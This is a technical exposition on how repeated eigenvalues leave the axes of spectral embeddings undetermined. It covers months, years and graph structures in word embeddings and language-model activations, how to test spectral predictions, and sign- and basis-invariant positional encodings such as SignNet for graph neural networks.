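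A repeated eigenvalue adds a different freedom. Suppose m patterns share the eigenvalue λ, and let V and B be the corresponding columns of Φ and U. Their contribution to W is √λ VBᵀ. If we rotate both sets of columns by the same Q, the contribution is

√λ (VQ)(BQ)ᵀ = √λ VQQᵀBᵀ = √λ VBᵀ,

so W has not changed at all. Rotating U alone moves the points to a new place in activation space, whereas rotating V and B together leaves every point where it was and only describes it with different axes. The second operation needs equal eigenvalues. If λ₁ and λ₂ differ, the matrix between V and B is no longer a multiple of the identity, and Q does not cancel.

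We can see the effect in how an analyst finds principal components. In the plane of two patterns, the total squared spread of the words along a direction at angle θ to the first axis is

λ₁ cos²θ + λ₂ sin²θ.

If λ₁ is larger, the spread is greatest at θ = 0, and the analyst can find that axis in the activations even though the theory did not predict its direction. If the eigenvalues are equal, the spread is λ in every direction, so there is no axis of greatest spread. The software still returns a first principal component, but rounding errors or noise determine its direction. An analyst might see January at one end of this component and July at the other and call it a winter–summer axis, but on an exactly symmetric ring, an axis from April to October would be equally valid.

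The choice of basis matters when we keep only part of an eigenspace. Suppose a model had room for only one dimension of the months' first plane. It could store √(2λ/n) cos(2πj/n − α) for any α, and every choice would approximate the full matrix equally well. But the distances between months would depend on α. February would coincide with December at α = 0 and with January at α = 15°. A theorem by Karkada and colleagues on reading dates from a limited number of components excludes this case by assuming that the cutoff does not split an eigenspace.

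Three-dimensional plots of the months routinely show only one of two components that share an eigenvalue. The first two components are a complete pair and form the circle. The third, which belongs to another pair and has two cycles per year, bends the circle into the saddle shape that Karkada and colleagues and others call a "Pringle". With exact symmetry, the theory predicts a saddle but not which months are at its high points, which could be January and July or equally well February and August.

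Models such as word2vec, which have separate vectors for words and contexts, allow even more freedom, because any invertible matrix A can transform the word vectors. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) notes that this leaves d² numbers free in d dimensions. Most choices of A would stretch the circle of months into an ellipse. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) points out that some of these changes alter scores on standard word tasks, so one embedding can outscore another because of an arbitrary choice.

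Karkada and colleagues remove this wider freedom by assuming that the word matrix W and the context matrix W′ satisfy WᵀW = W′ᵀW′ at the start of training. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps the difference between the two products constant, so they remain equal. Only orthogonal matrices A preserve this equality. The predicted circle therefore depends on the equality as well as on the symmetry of the word counts.

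### Months and years

Karkada and colleagues apply the same theory to the calendar months, which form a ring, and to the years from 1700 to 2020, which form a line. In both cases they assume that association decays exponentially with separation in time. Only the ring has repeated eigenvalues. The reason is easiest to see if we replace the separate words with a continuous range of times x from −1 to 1.

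With exponential fading, every eigenvector becomes a function that solves a second-order differential equation whose solutions are sines and cosines. The value and slope of a solution at one point determine it everywhere. On an open line, each end has its own fixed ratio of slope to value. Two solutions with the same eigenvalue have the same ratio at the left end, so one must be a multiple of the other. On a ring, the value and slope only have to return to where they started after a full lap. A sine and a cosine with the same whole number of cycles both do this, as does every mixture of them.

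As on the four-node path, reversal either preserves each eigenvector or flips its sign. Before centring, this leaves a pure cosine or a pure sine about the midpoint, with no other phase allowed. Subtracting the average shifts the cosines by a constant and changes their frequencies slightly, but Karkada and colleagues show that the frequencies still increase strictly, so all the eigenvalues remain different. If associations fade by a factor of e over half the range, their formulas give these eigenvalues:

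| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open line | 0.391 | 0.170 | 0.080 | 0.048 |
| Ring | 0.184 | 0.184 | 0.049 | 0.049 |

For the years, each principal component has a predicted curve that is fixed except for its sign, and changing the sign only flips the plot. The first component changes sign at the middle of the period, and the second is symmetric about that point. For the months, the precise version of the theorem holds "up to orthogonal transformations within degenerate subspaces", where "degenerate" means sharing an eigenvalue. The two coordinates in a plane must have equal amplitude and be a quarter of a cycle apart, but the starting phase is free.

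Karkada and colleagues state both predictions in the principal component basis. They multiply W by U, which leaves ΦΛ^½, and note that this is enough to recover the Gram matrix. The predictions therefore don't include U, so the comparisons with real models concern only the shape of the points.

The word counts came from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. In both the resulting word embeddings and Gemma 2 2B, the months formed a loop and the years an open curve, as predicted. The Gemma vectors were activations at the last position of short prompts, either "The month of the year is" followed by a month or "In the year" followed by a year. The theory also predicts that any two components of the years, plotted against each other, trace a *Lissajous curve*, the figure made by two sine waves of different frequencies at right angles. The Wikipedia embeddings traced such curves, with kinks at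 the two world wars because Wikipedia's many articles about those years break the assumption that every period is alike.

Some of the match depended on how Karkada and colleagues prepared the data. "May" is also a common verb, so they left it out when computing the principal axes of the word embeddings. In Gemma, May was out of place when the prompt was a single word, but with the longer prompt the distortion faded from layer to layer. Gemma processes years digit by digit, which makes 1735, 1835 and 1935 more alike than the theory predicts. The frequencies and relative sizes of the components agreed with the predictions, but their absolute sizes usually did not. Karkada and colleagues attribute this to the negative eigenvalues of M*, which the embeddings include with their signs removed but the fitted curve omits.

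Storan and colleagues tested the prediction for the months on a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. They kept "may" only where the neighbouring words suggested a date. The first four eigenvalues of the centred matrix were 2.17, 1.59, 0.88 and 0.76, which form only rough pairs. The first two would be equal on a perfect ring, and their difference stretches the circle by about 17% in one direction. To compare prediction and data, the researchers fitted one rotation or reflection in each plane, which is exactly the freedom the basis ambiguity allows. The predicted and measured vectors for each month then had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means the same direction.

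A fitted rotation always improves the agreement somewhat, but here it adjusts only one angle and a possible reflection for the 24 coordinates in each plane. When they shuffled the month labels and fitted again, the average agreement was only 0.35, so the fitting accounts for little of the match. The years are still a stricter test of the theory, because a component with the wrong phase would lower the agreement there, while on the months the fitted rotation would correct the same error.

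### Whether a choice of axes is a gap in the theory

One can object that a theory never has to explain a choice of coordinates. This view has long been standard for word vectors. *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018) treats two embeddings as essentially identical if a rotation turns one into the other, and compares embeddings only through their inner products. Storan and colleagues likewise write that the freedoms in their theorem do not amount to "structural" changes.

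Comparisons between trained models support the objection up to a point. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares different models' vectors for the same words. Before any map was fitted, the cosine similarities between words correlated at 0.76 across language models. The paper also scores how closely a rotation relates two models' vectors, with 1 meaning an exact rotation. This score was 0.77 in late layers, against 0.40 for shuffled word pairs. The relations between words are thus much more similar across models than they would be by chance. A theory of these relations explains what the models share, although each model's vectors have their own orientation.

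The objection is also correct about a set of points considered alone. If the months form an exact circle, no axis within it is special, so a theory that specifies no axis is complete in that respect. We can even rotate a whole layer's activations without changing what the neurons compute, as long as we apply the same rotation to the directions they read from and write to.

But that argument requires rotating the neurons along with the points. If only the points rotate, each neuron responds to different months. The orientation of the months relative to the neurons is therefore a property of the network rather than a choice of coordinates, and the Gram matrix of the months does not determine it.

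*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives a small example. Inputs lie on a circle, and four neurons read from directions 90 degrees apart, starting at an offset φ. Each neuron outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. For four inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, each input activates exactly one neuron if φ = 0, and the outputs for neighbouring inputs have inner product 0. If φ = 45°, each input activates two neurons and the inner product is ½. For any φ between 0 and 90 degrees, the inner product for neighbouring inputs is sin φ cos φ, while each output's inner product with itself is 1.

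The inputs, and therefore their Gram matrix, are the same at every offset, and a linear readout can recover the input perfectly at every offset. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove more generally that shifting a code in this way never changes how well a suitably adjusted readout can perform a task that respects the symmetry. Good performance therefore doesn't determine the offset, but the offset does change the geometry of the neurons' outputs. So even a theory concerned only with shapes must include the neuron directions to predict the shape in the next layer.

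The size of this effect depends on the number of neurons. With eight evenly spaced neurons, the inner product between the outputs for neighbouring inputs varies only from 0.25 to 0.35 times an output's inner product with itself. With sixteen, it varies from 0.30 to 0.33. A network that covers the circle densely and evenly would have nearly the same output geometry at any offset. But the inputs that a single neuron responds to depend on the offset, however many neurons there are.

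Individual neurons matter whenever researchers study only some of them. *Geometric Stability* (2026) points out that a rotation preserves the full Gram matrix but can change the geometry measured from half of the coordinates. A simple case is the one-dimensional version of the months, where February coincides with either December or January depending on α.

SAE latents are particular directions too, so they raise the same issue. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways latents can rebuild a curved set of points. A few latents can span the space that contains the curve, or many latents can each cover a short stretch of the curve. Several arrangements can fit the same curve equally well, so two training runs can learn different latents without either being wrong. The paper gives this as one reason SAE latents vary between runs.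 If the months lie on a circle, for example, a latent that peaks in March could reflect where that run happened to place its latents around the circle, even if nothing in the network distinguishes March from the other months.

Whether a network's feature directions are arbitrary is an empirical question. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) explains that if they were, a single neuron could represent any feature without changing the network's outputs. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) calls this the *arbitrary basis hypothesis* and contrasts it with the *convergent basis hypothesis*, on which separately trained networks arrive at similar neurons. It reports that the neuron axes of differently built and differently trained networks align more closely than expected by chance. The Gram matrix is the same for every rotation, so something else must account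 for that alignment.

For the years, the spectral account suggests candidate directions. Each principal component is a definite line in activation space, so a researcher can locate it and measure whether any neuron or latent points along it. For an exactly symmetric ring of months, the account determines a plane but no particular direction within it.

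## Nearly repeated eigenvalues and how to test a spectral prediction

Word counts are never exactly symmetric. December and January co-occur slightly more or less often than June and July, so the eigenvalues of a measured matrix almost always differ, and software returns definite eigenvectors. A small irregularity in the data then determines the axes, which exact symmetry would leave undetermined. A test of a spectral prediction has to separate the effects of this irregularity from what the theory predicts.

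### How a small irregularity chooses the axes

Suppose L has an eigenvalue λ of multiplicity m, and the columns of V are an orthonormal basis of its eigenspace. Add a small symmetric change εE, and let v be an eigenvector of L + εE whose eigenvalue λ′ is close to λ. Multiply (L + εE)v = λ′v from the left by Vᵀ. Since VᵀL = λVᵀ, this gives

VᵀEv = ((λ′ − λ)/ε) Vᵀv.

As ε shrinks, v approaches some vector Vq inside the eigenspace, and the equation becomes

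(VᵀEV)q = μq, with λ′ ≈ λ + εμ.

The m-by-m matrix VᵀEV is the irregularity restricted to the eigenspace. Its eigenvectors q give the new axes, and its eigenvalues μ give the rates at which the repeated eigenvalues separate. The size ε no longer appears in the equation for q, so as ε goes to zero the axes depend only on the pattern of the irregularity. A change of one part in a million gives essentially the same axes as a change of one part in a hundred with the same pattern.

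In a ring of twelve months where every edge has weight 1, raising the weight between December and January to 1 + ε adds ε(x_Dec − x_Jan)² to the energy of any numbering x. With angles measured from the midpoint of the heavier edge, January is at 15° and December at −15°. Before the change, the slowest waves are √(1/6) cos θ and √(1/6) sin θ, both with eigenvalue 0.268.

The cosine is even about the edge, so it has the same value in December and January. The extra weight therefore adds nothing to its energy, and its eigenvalue stays at 0.268 for every ε. The sine is odd about the edge, and its values in the two months differ by 2√(1/6) sin 15° = 0.211. The square of this difference is 0.045, so the sine's eigenvalue rises to about 0.268 + 0.045ε.

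The axes are now fixed up to sign. The smoothest non-constant eigenvector has one extreme between December and January and the other between June and July. If we strengthen the edge between January and February instead, both axes rotate by 30°, even if ε is one millionth. If we weaken the December–January edge, the axes keep their directions but swap order, because the odd wave now has the lower eigenvalue.

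When many edges deviate at once, their effects partly cancel. A wave √(1/6) cos(θ − α) gains energy 0.045 times the sum of ε_φ sin²(φ − α), where ε_φ is the extra weight of the edge with its midpoint at angle φ. Because sin²(φ − α) equals ½ − ½cos(2φ − 2α), only the part of the extra weights that completes two cycles per year makes this energy depend on α. To first order, links that are stronger around both January and July would therefore split the pair, but links whose strength follows a single cosine over the year, with a peak in winter, would not.

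Some large departures from the model leave the choice of axes undetermined. Karkada and colleagues found that the month counts on Wikipedia fit their exponential curve well except on the diagonal of M*, which pairs each month with itself. Adding the same κ to every diagonal entry raises every eigenvalue by κ and leaves the eigenvectors and the gaps between eigenvalues unchanged.

### Why the plane is stable when its axes are not

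The plane of the two slowest waves is much harder to move than the axes inside it. Write Δ for the whole change to L, let v be an eigenvector of L + Δ with length 1 and eigenvalue λ′, and let w be an eigenvector of L with some other eigenvalue ν. Multiplying (L + Δ)v = λ′v by wᵀ gives

wᵀv = wᵀΔv / (λ′ − ν).

This is the amount of v that leaks into the direction w. Squaring and adding over all the eigenvectors outside the old eigenspace gives

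sin θ ≤ ‖Δv‖ / gap,

where θ is the angle between v and the old eigenspace, and the gap is the smallest distance from λ′ to any of the other old eigenvalues. The Davis–Kahan theorem extends this to a whole eigenspace at once. If θ is the largest angle between the old eigenspace and the new one, then sin θ ≤ ‖Δ‖/gap. Here ‖Δ‖ is the greatest factor by which Δ can stretch a vector, and the gap separates the new group of eigenvalues from the other old ones.

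On the twelve-node ring, the next eigenvalue above 0.268 is 1, a gap of 0.732. The constant vector's eigenvalue, 0, is closer, but the constant vector is an eigenvector of every Laplacian, so the plane cannot turn toward it. If one edge's weight increases by ε = 0.1, ‖Δ‖ is 0.2 and the bound limits the plane's turn to about 16°. Solving for the eigenvectors gives a turn of only 0.8°. The bound is loose because it uses the most that Δ can stretch any unit vector, and Δ stretches slow waves much less because they barely change across a single edge.

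Inside the plane the gap is zero, so the theorem puts no limit on how far the axes can turn. If two eigenvalues differ by a small amount s, the stability of their axes depends on s. If a further irregularity has equal diagonal entries and off-diagonal entry b in the basis of the two eigenvectors, the axes turn by an angle θ with tan 2θ = 2b/s. They turn by 22.5° when b is half of s, and by nearly 45° when b is much larger than s. The same instability occurs in graph neural networks that take eigenvectors as inputs.

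How much this matters depends on the data. In the Wikipedia sample that Storan, Tolias and Miolane analysed in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026), the leading eigenvalues for the months were 2.17, 1.59 and 0.88. The first two differ by 0.58, and the second and third by 0.71. The first two axes are therefore almost as well separated from each other as their plane is from the third axis. These two axes could reflect how English speakers write about months, or they could be an accident of this 17-million-word sample. Computing them separately from two halves of the text would help to tell which, since accidental axes should differ between the halves.

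### Deleting the months' own co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues used the gap to explain an otherwise surprising experiment. In the matrix M* for 25,000 Wikipedia words, they set P_ij = P_iP_j for every pair of months, as though months appeared together as often as chance predicts. This turned all 144 entries of the month block into zeros. An exact fit to the altered matrix would reproduce those zeros, but in a 1,000-dimensional embedding the months still formed a circle in the right order. As before, they left May out when calculating the axes. The inner products between the month vectors also came close to the original entries.

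The explanation is that many other words carry information about the time of year. "Ski" appears with "December" more often than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Karkada and colleagues model this by giving each word i a centre t_i in the year, and by letting its probability at date t be P(i)(1 + g(t − t_i)). The function g peaks at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words occur independently once the date is known, averaging over all dates gives

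P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)[1 + K(t_i − t_j)],

so the association between two words depends only on how far apart their centres are. For N seasonal words spread evenly over the year, the matrix is circulant and its eigenvectors are waves across the whole seasonal vocabulary.

Each eigenvalue is a sum over N words, so it grows in proportion to N, and so does the gap between the eigenvalues of one pair of waves and the next. The deletion changes 144 entries of M*, none larger than 2, so ‖Δ‖ is at most 24 for any vocabulary size. By the Davis–Kahan bound, the planes therefore turn by an angle that shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. Each month's entries in the waves shrink only as 1/√N, so the error also becomes small relative to the months' coordinates.

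Karkada and colleagues conclude that the leading eigenvectors are not perturbed in the limit of large N. Strictly, their argument shows only that each plane is unperturbed, so the two eigenvectors within it can still rotate. This rotation does not change the circle, because the months' inner products depend only on the eigenvalues and the projectors.

A smaller version of the experiment tests the explanation more directly. Karkada and colleagues kept only the twelve months and ten seasonal words as helpers, again with the month block set to zero, and still recovered the order of the months. They lost the order when the helpers were the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead. When they drew helpers from the hundred most seasonal words, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of helpers, and it was lower than with random words. They ranked words as seasonal by how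 their similarity to the month vectors varied around the year, so they selected the helpers for the property that the reconstruction needs. The result shows that a few such words are enough, but not how strongly an ordinary word contributes.

### Graphs that a model reads in its prompt

Park and colleagues specified the graph themselves instead of estimating it from text. They placed common, unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on the nodes of a graph and gave Llama 3.1 8B a long prompt built from the graph's edges. For a 4 × 4 grid, the prompt followed a random walk from each word to a neighbouring one. For a ring of ten words, it listed random pairs of neighbours. The third graph was a 30-node piece of a hexagonal (honeycomb) lattice.

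At a chosen layer, they averaged each word's activations over the latest 50 tokens and computed the principal components of these averages. As the prompt grew longer, plots of the first two components took on the shape of the graph. In one prompt, "apple" and "orange" were on opposite sides of a ring. Their vectors were still close together in layer 6 but nearly opposite in layer 26.

The Dirichlet energy of the averages also fell and reached its minimum shortly before the model began to predict valid neighbours reliably. Park and colleagues then intervened on the activations by replacing the first two coordinates of the current word with those of another node, and checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other node. The prediction was such a neighbour in 61% of cases on the ring and 57% on the grid, against 20% and 17% without the intervention. Replacing three coordinates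 raised the figures to 77% and 68%. Because the intervention replaces everything in the chosen subspace, its result does not depend on the choice of axes within that subspace.

Their theorem equates the principal components with the spectral embedding when the relevant singular values differ. The proof rests on the identity

energy of H = sum over k of σ_k² × energy of u_k,

where H is the matrix of averaged activations, u_k is a pattern of length 1 across the words, and σ_k is its spread. To stop all the words from collapsing to one point, the theorem requires the spreads to be at least ε₁ > ε₂ > … > 0. The cheapest arrangement then makes every spread as small as allowed and gives the larger spreads to the smoother patterns.

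This condition concerns the spreads in the representation, not the eigenvalues of the graph. On the ring of ten, the two slowest patterns both have energy 0.382, so together they contribute 0.382(σ₂² + σ₃²) whichever perpendicular pair we choose in their plane. Unequal spreads turn the circle into an ellipse and give the principal components definite axes, but every orientation of the ellipse has the same energy. The vectors z⁽²⁾ and z⁽³⁾, which the theorem identifies with the components, are an arbitrary perpendicular pair from that plane. On the ring, and on the grid, where the eigenvalue 0.586 is repeated, the theorem therefore holds only up to a rotation or reflection.

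Even the grid's visible distortion does not determine the axes. Park and colleagues' plots are wide in the middle and narrow at the edges, which they attribute to the random walk visiting the four inner nodes more often. Karkada and colleagues obtain a similar distortion from a grid on which association fades exponentially with distance. Either cause has all eight symmetries of the square, so neither can split the first pair of eigenvalues. The axes in any given prompt must come from something less symmetric, such as the particular walk or the words' ordinary meanings.

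### What the published cosines establish

Park and colleagues measured the agreement as the absolute cosine between the first component and z⁽²⁾, and between the second component and z⁽³⁾. The absolute value removes the sign ambiguity but not the rotation ambiguity. They do not explain how they chose z⁽²⁾ and z⁽³⁾ within the shared plane.

Suppose the model's plane matched the prediction perfectly but its axes were turned by a random angle θ. Both cosines would equal |cos θ|, and their average over all angles would be

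(2/π) × ∫ cos θ dθ from 0 to π/2 = 2/π ≈ 0.64.

A perfect prediction of the plane would score 0.64 on average, but could score anything from 0 to 1. Unrelated patterns average about 0.27 on ten nodes, 0.21 on sixteen and 0.15 on thirty. If the predicted plane is perfect, a random rotation within it gives cosines of at least 0.93 about 24% of the time, so the ring's scores of 0.942 and 0.930 are weak evidence that anything predicted the axes.

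The reported cosines still give a lower bound on how much the planes overlap. Let the columns of V be z⁽²⁾ and z⁽³⁾, and let the columns of P be the first two principal components, each scaled to length 1. VᵀP is a 2-by-2 table of cosines, and Park and colleagues report its diagonal. The *projector overlap* is half the sum of the squares of all four entries, which equals half the trace of VVᵀPPᵀ. It is 1 if the planes coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular, and rotating either basis leaves it unchanged. The two unreported squares cannot be negative, so the overlap is at least half the sum of the two reported squares.

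| Graph | First component and z⁽²⁾ | Second component and z⁽³⁾ | Minimum overlap | Average overlap of a random plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 16 nodes | 0.950 | 0.954 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| Ring, 10 nodes | 0.942 | 0.930 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Hexagonal, 30 nodes | 0.745 | 0.755 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

The planes for the grid and the ring agree closely with the prediction, regardless of how Park and colleagues chose the comparison vectors. The hexagonal result is ambiguous. The two cosines must be equal if the plane matches perfectly, and the nearly equal values of 0.745 and 0.755 are consistent with a rotation of about 41° within the predicted plane. But a plane tilted away from the prediction could give the same values. The cosines between the first component and z⁽³⁾, and between the second component and z⁽²⁾, would distinguish these two cases.

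### Comparisons that do not depend on the axes

The table VᵀP also gives the *principal angles* between two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of VᵀP. The overlap is the average of the squared cosines, so it can be high even when one direction matches badly, but the largest angle will then be large. The Davis–Kahan theorem bounds this largest angle, so a researcher can check whether a mismatch is larger than the known irregularity in the data could cause.

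Neither measure accounts for distances within the plane, so an ellipse scores as well as a circle. *Procrustes alignment* does account for them. If X holds the predicted coordinates and Y the measured ones, it finds the orthogonal matrix Q that makes YQ as close as possible to X. The singular value decomposition YᵀX = AΣBᵀ gives Q = ABᵀ. The remaining distance between YQ and X is the error, which Karkada and colleagues used in the experiment with helper words.

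The fit should allow only the rotations that the theory leaves undetermined. Twelve months have eleven components after centring, and rotating them all together adjusts 55 angles. For a ring, the theory leaves only five angles free, one in each of five planes, along with a possible reflection in each plane and the sign of the last component. A full rotation can mix a wave of one cycle per year with a wave of two, which can hide errors when the comparison is meant to test each frequency separately.

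Comparing Gram matrices requires no fit, because a rotation leaves them unchanged. The prediction specifies an inner product for each of the 66 pairs of months. On a ring, one can also check the symmetry assumption by measuring how much the inner products vary among pairs that are the same number of months apart. But components with large eigenvalues dominate the comparison, so it is a weak test of the finer waves.

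In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) repeated Park and colleagues' experiment with measures of this kind. They tested three sizes of Gemma 3 and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on grids and on lines of 16 or 25 words. They measured the Dirichlet energy divided by the sum of squared distances over all pairs of words, and the correlation between distances in activation space and the number of steps separating the words on the graph. In most cases the energy ratio fell and the correlation rose as the prompt grew, though some combinations of model and graph later got worse. Lepori and colleagues did not try a stricter test that the lines allow, which is to compute cosines with individual eigenvectors. All the eigenvalues of a line differ, so these cosines would have no free angle.

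A good match in shape does not guarantee that a model can use the geometry. When Lepori and colleagues put the walk in a user's message and asked for the next word, the models often failed to name a valid neighbour. They did much better when the walk was in the model's own partly written reply, although the measured geometry was about equally good both times.

The match also doesn't show which mechanism produces the geometry. Park and colleagues propose that the model implicitly minimises energy. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* proposes a simpler process, in which the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours, so this produces valid steps without any map of the graph. If the same process mixed some of each neighbour's vector into a word's own,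 it would also smooth the representation. On a graph where all edges have the same weight, one round of mixing multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue λ by 1 − cλ, for some small constant c, so patterns with the smallest eigenvalues fade least and patterns with equal eigenvalues fade equally. Smoothing and energy minimisation would then favour the same planes, and neither would determine the axes within them.

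### Graphs that a model memorises in its weights

Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied graphs that a network learns during training instead of from its prompt. They trained small models only on pairs of adjacent nodes until the models had memorised every edge. The graphs included a ring of 15 nodes and a 4 × 4 grid. The simplest model had one layer of node vectors, which it used both to read a node and to predict the next. These vectors had 100 dimensions, far more than either graph has nodes. They measured how much of the trained vectors lay along each Laplacian eigenvector and found that the simplest model used only two dimensions for the ring and two for the grid.

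Their approximate account of training explains where the axes come from. Each of the 100 coordinates starts as a random list of numbers, one per node. Training multiplies the coordinate's component along each eigenvector by a factor that depends on the eigenvalue, and the slow eigenvectors come to dominate. Two eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue have the same factor, so their components keep the proportions they had at the random start.

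The random start also makes the two patterns slightly unequal overall. With 100 random coordinates, the typical ratio between the largest and smallest spread in the plane is about 1.13. If training preserved this ratio, the principal components would have clear axes that changed with the random seed. The bars in a chart of individual eigenvectors would then depend on which basis the software returned, but the sum of their squares within each pair would not.

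Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn that a plot can appear to show global structure when the vectors contain only local information. Their example is a path whose nodes have the vectors (1, 1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 1, 0, …) and so on, so each node resembles only its immediate neighbours. Joining the ends of such a path to make a ring of twelve nodes shows the problem clearly. The inner products are 2 for a node with itself, 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. The matrix of inner products is circulant, with eigenvalues 2 + 2cos(2πk/12), and the nodes form a perfect circle when plotted on the first two principal components. The projector overlap with the predicted plane is exactly 1.

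The other measures show the difference. The circle contains only 37% of the variance, and the next pair of components contains 30%. Over the 66 pairs of nodes, the inner products have a correlation of only 0.68 with those of a true circle. A matching plane is therefore weak evidence for global structure unless the eigenvalues or the Gram matrix also match.

Some trained networks have no spectral shape. In a three-layer linear network, Noroozizadeh and colleagues varied the scale of the random starting values for the node vectors. With a small scale, the network arranged the nodes of the ring by their positions around it. With a large scale and a low learning rate, it memorised the same edges in a middle layer and left the node vectors almost perpendicular to one another. Whether the spectral account holds thus depends on how a network trains as well as on its graph, so a test has to be able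 to return a negative result.

### When the test searches for its own answer

Researchers often have good reasons to look beyond the first two components. In Llama 3.2 1B, Park and colleagues found the ring in the second and third components. When their prompts rearranged the days of the week, the energy decreased in the third and fourth components, where the new ring appeared. Karkada and colleagues left out Gemma's first component for US states because it separated two-token names, such as "New York", from shorter ones. Park and colleagues also varied the layer, taking the cosines for the ring from layer 10, where it was visible, and those for the other two graphs from the last layer.

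Each such choice makes a good match by chance more likely. The seven days of the week have six components after centring, which form 15 pairs, and a ring of seven has waves of three frequencies. Searching every pair and frequency across the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B means 1,170 comparisons. A random pair of components overlaps a predicted plane by 1/3 on average, because the plane's two dimensions are divided among only six components. The best of the 1,170 overlaps will be much larger, and discarding words that fit badly raises it further.

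Rotating the plot can also discard part of a prediction. The years of history form an open line with distinct eigenvalues, so the theory predicts which component should be the slow wave and which the faster one. An analyst who rotates the plot until a parabola appears tests only whether some curve bends. Such a fit is still informative if the analyst repeats the whole procedure with shuffled labels, including the choice of layer, components, rotation and outliers, and compares the best scores. Shuffling only after choosing the layer and components underestimates how well chance alone can fit. It is cleaner to choose them on one set of prompts and measure the agreement on another.

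## Graph networks built to ignore sign and basis

A *graph neural network* takes a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and predicts something about it. Many of these networks also take the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian as input, so their designers have had to handle the eigenvectors' arbitrary signs and bases. Their work gives precise results on what a network can learn from eigenvectors without depending on those arbitrary choices.

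### Why a network needs positions

Most graph neural networks work by *message passing*. Each node starts with a list of features, and each layer updates that list using the lists of the node's neighbours. This method may not capture the overall shape of a graph. For example, every node has two neighbours both in a ring of six nodes and in a pair of separate triangles. If all the nodes in both graphs start with the same features, they all still match after every layer, so the network cannot distinguish the ring from the triangles.

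A *graph transformer* instead lets every node exchange information with every other node in a single layer. Grötschla, Xie and Wattenhofer (2024) explain in *Benchmarking Positional Encodings for GNNs and Graph Transformers* that the edges then no longer control the exchange, so the network has no information about which nodes are connected unless it is supplied in some other form. Language models have a similar problem with word order, and many solve it by adding a code for each word's place in the text. The counterpart for a graph is a *positional encoding*, a set of extra features that describe where a node is in the graph.

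A graph's nodes have no inherent order, so the encoding has to come from the edges. One common choice gives node i the i-th entries of the k smoothest Laplacian eigenvectors, which are its coordinates in the spectral embedding. Eigenvalues also help distinguish graphs. The pair of triangles has two independent eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0, because each triangle can have its own constant value, while the ring has only one.

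A network should give the same answer for a molecule regardless of the order in which the file lists its atoms, but reordering the atoms may change the eigenvectors. The eigenvectors can also change when the order stays the same. Lim and colleagues found that the standard numerical libraries NumPy and SciPy tend to return different signs or bases for the same matrix. SciPy's routine for large sparse matrices starts from a random vector, so the signs or bases it returns vary between calls. Two copies of one molecule can therefore reach the network with different features, and the network has to learn from examples that they are equivalent.

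### Random flips and rotations

The early remedy was to flip the sign of each eigenvector at random during training to teach the network to ignore signs. Eight eigenvectors have 256 possible sign combinations and 16 have 65,536, so training covers only some of them for any one graph, and the network learns the invariance only approximately.

Random sign flips also don't account for rotations. On a ring, flipping the signs of the slowest cosine and sine produces four bases: the original, two reflections of it and a half turn. A basis rotated by 15° is equally valid, but no combination of flips produces it.

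Rotations matter for real graphs. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of the 12,000 graphs in ZINC, a common benchmark set of molecules, had at least one repeated eigenvalue. The largest multiplicity was 9, in graphs of at most 37 nodes.

The 64% figure counts molecules with a repeated eigenvalue anywhere in the spectrum, and many of these repetitions may involve only a few atoms. The count is for the normalised Laplacian I − D^(−½)AD^(−½), a rescaled version of L. If two atoms are each bonded only to the same third atom, the vector with 1 on one, −1 on the other and 0 elsewhere is an eigenvector of this matrix with eigenvalue 1. A molecule with two such pairs therefore has a repeated eigenvalue, whatever the rest of its structure. Such repetitions need not affect the smoothest eigenvectors, so the figure is not the share of molecules whose leading coordinates are ambiguous.

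### SignNet

Lim and colleagues built the invariance into the network instead of leaving it to training. Their *SignNet* applies a network φ to each eigenvector v and to its negative, and adds the results:

φ(v) + φ(−v).

Replacing v by −v only swaps the two terms in φ(v) + φ(−v), so the sum does not change. Any sign-invariant function can be written in this form. If h(v) = h(−v) for every v, then φ = h/2 gives φ(v) + φ(−v) = h(v). A second network, ρ, combines the results from all the eigenvectors.

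How much SignNet retains about an eigenvector v depends on φ. If φ replaces every negative entry with zero, then φ(v) + φ(−v) gives the absolute values |v|. Along a path of four nodes, the patterns (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) have the same absolute values, although the first changes sign once and the second three times. If φ is a message-passing network, it can multiply each node's entry by each neighbour's entry before SignNet adds φ(v) and φ(−v). These products are the same for v and −v, and they distinguish the two patterns.

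In 2022 Lim and colleagues tested SignNet on ZINC, where the task is to predict a numerical property of each molecule. The table gives the average absolute error for four existing networks. The third and fourth columns use the same 8 or 16 eigenvectors.

| Network | No encoding | Random flips | SignNet | SignNet, all eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatedGCN | 0.252 | 0.198 | 0.121 | 0.100 |
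| Sparse Transformer | 0.283 | 0.223 | 0.115 | 0.102 |
| GINE | 0.170 | 0.178 | 0.147 | 0.102 |
| PNA | 0.133 | 0.132 | 0.105 | 0.084 |

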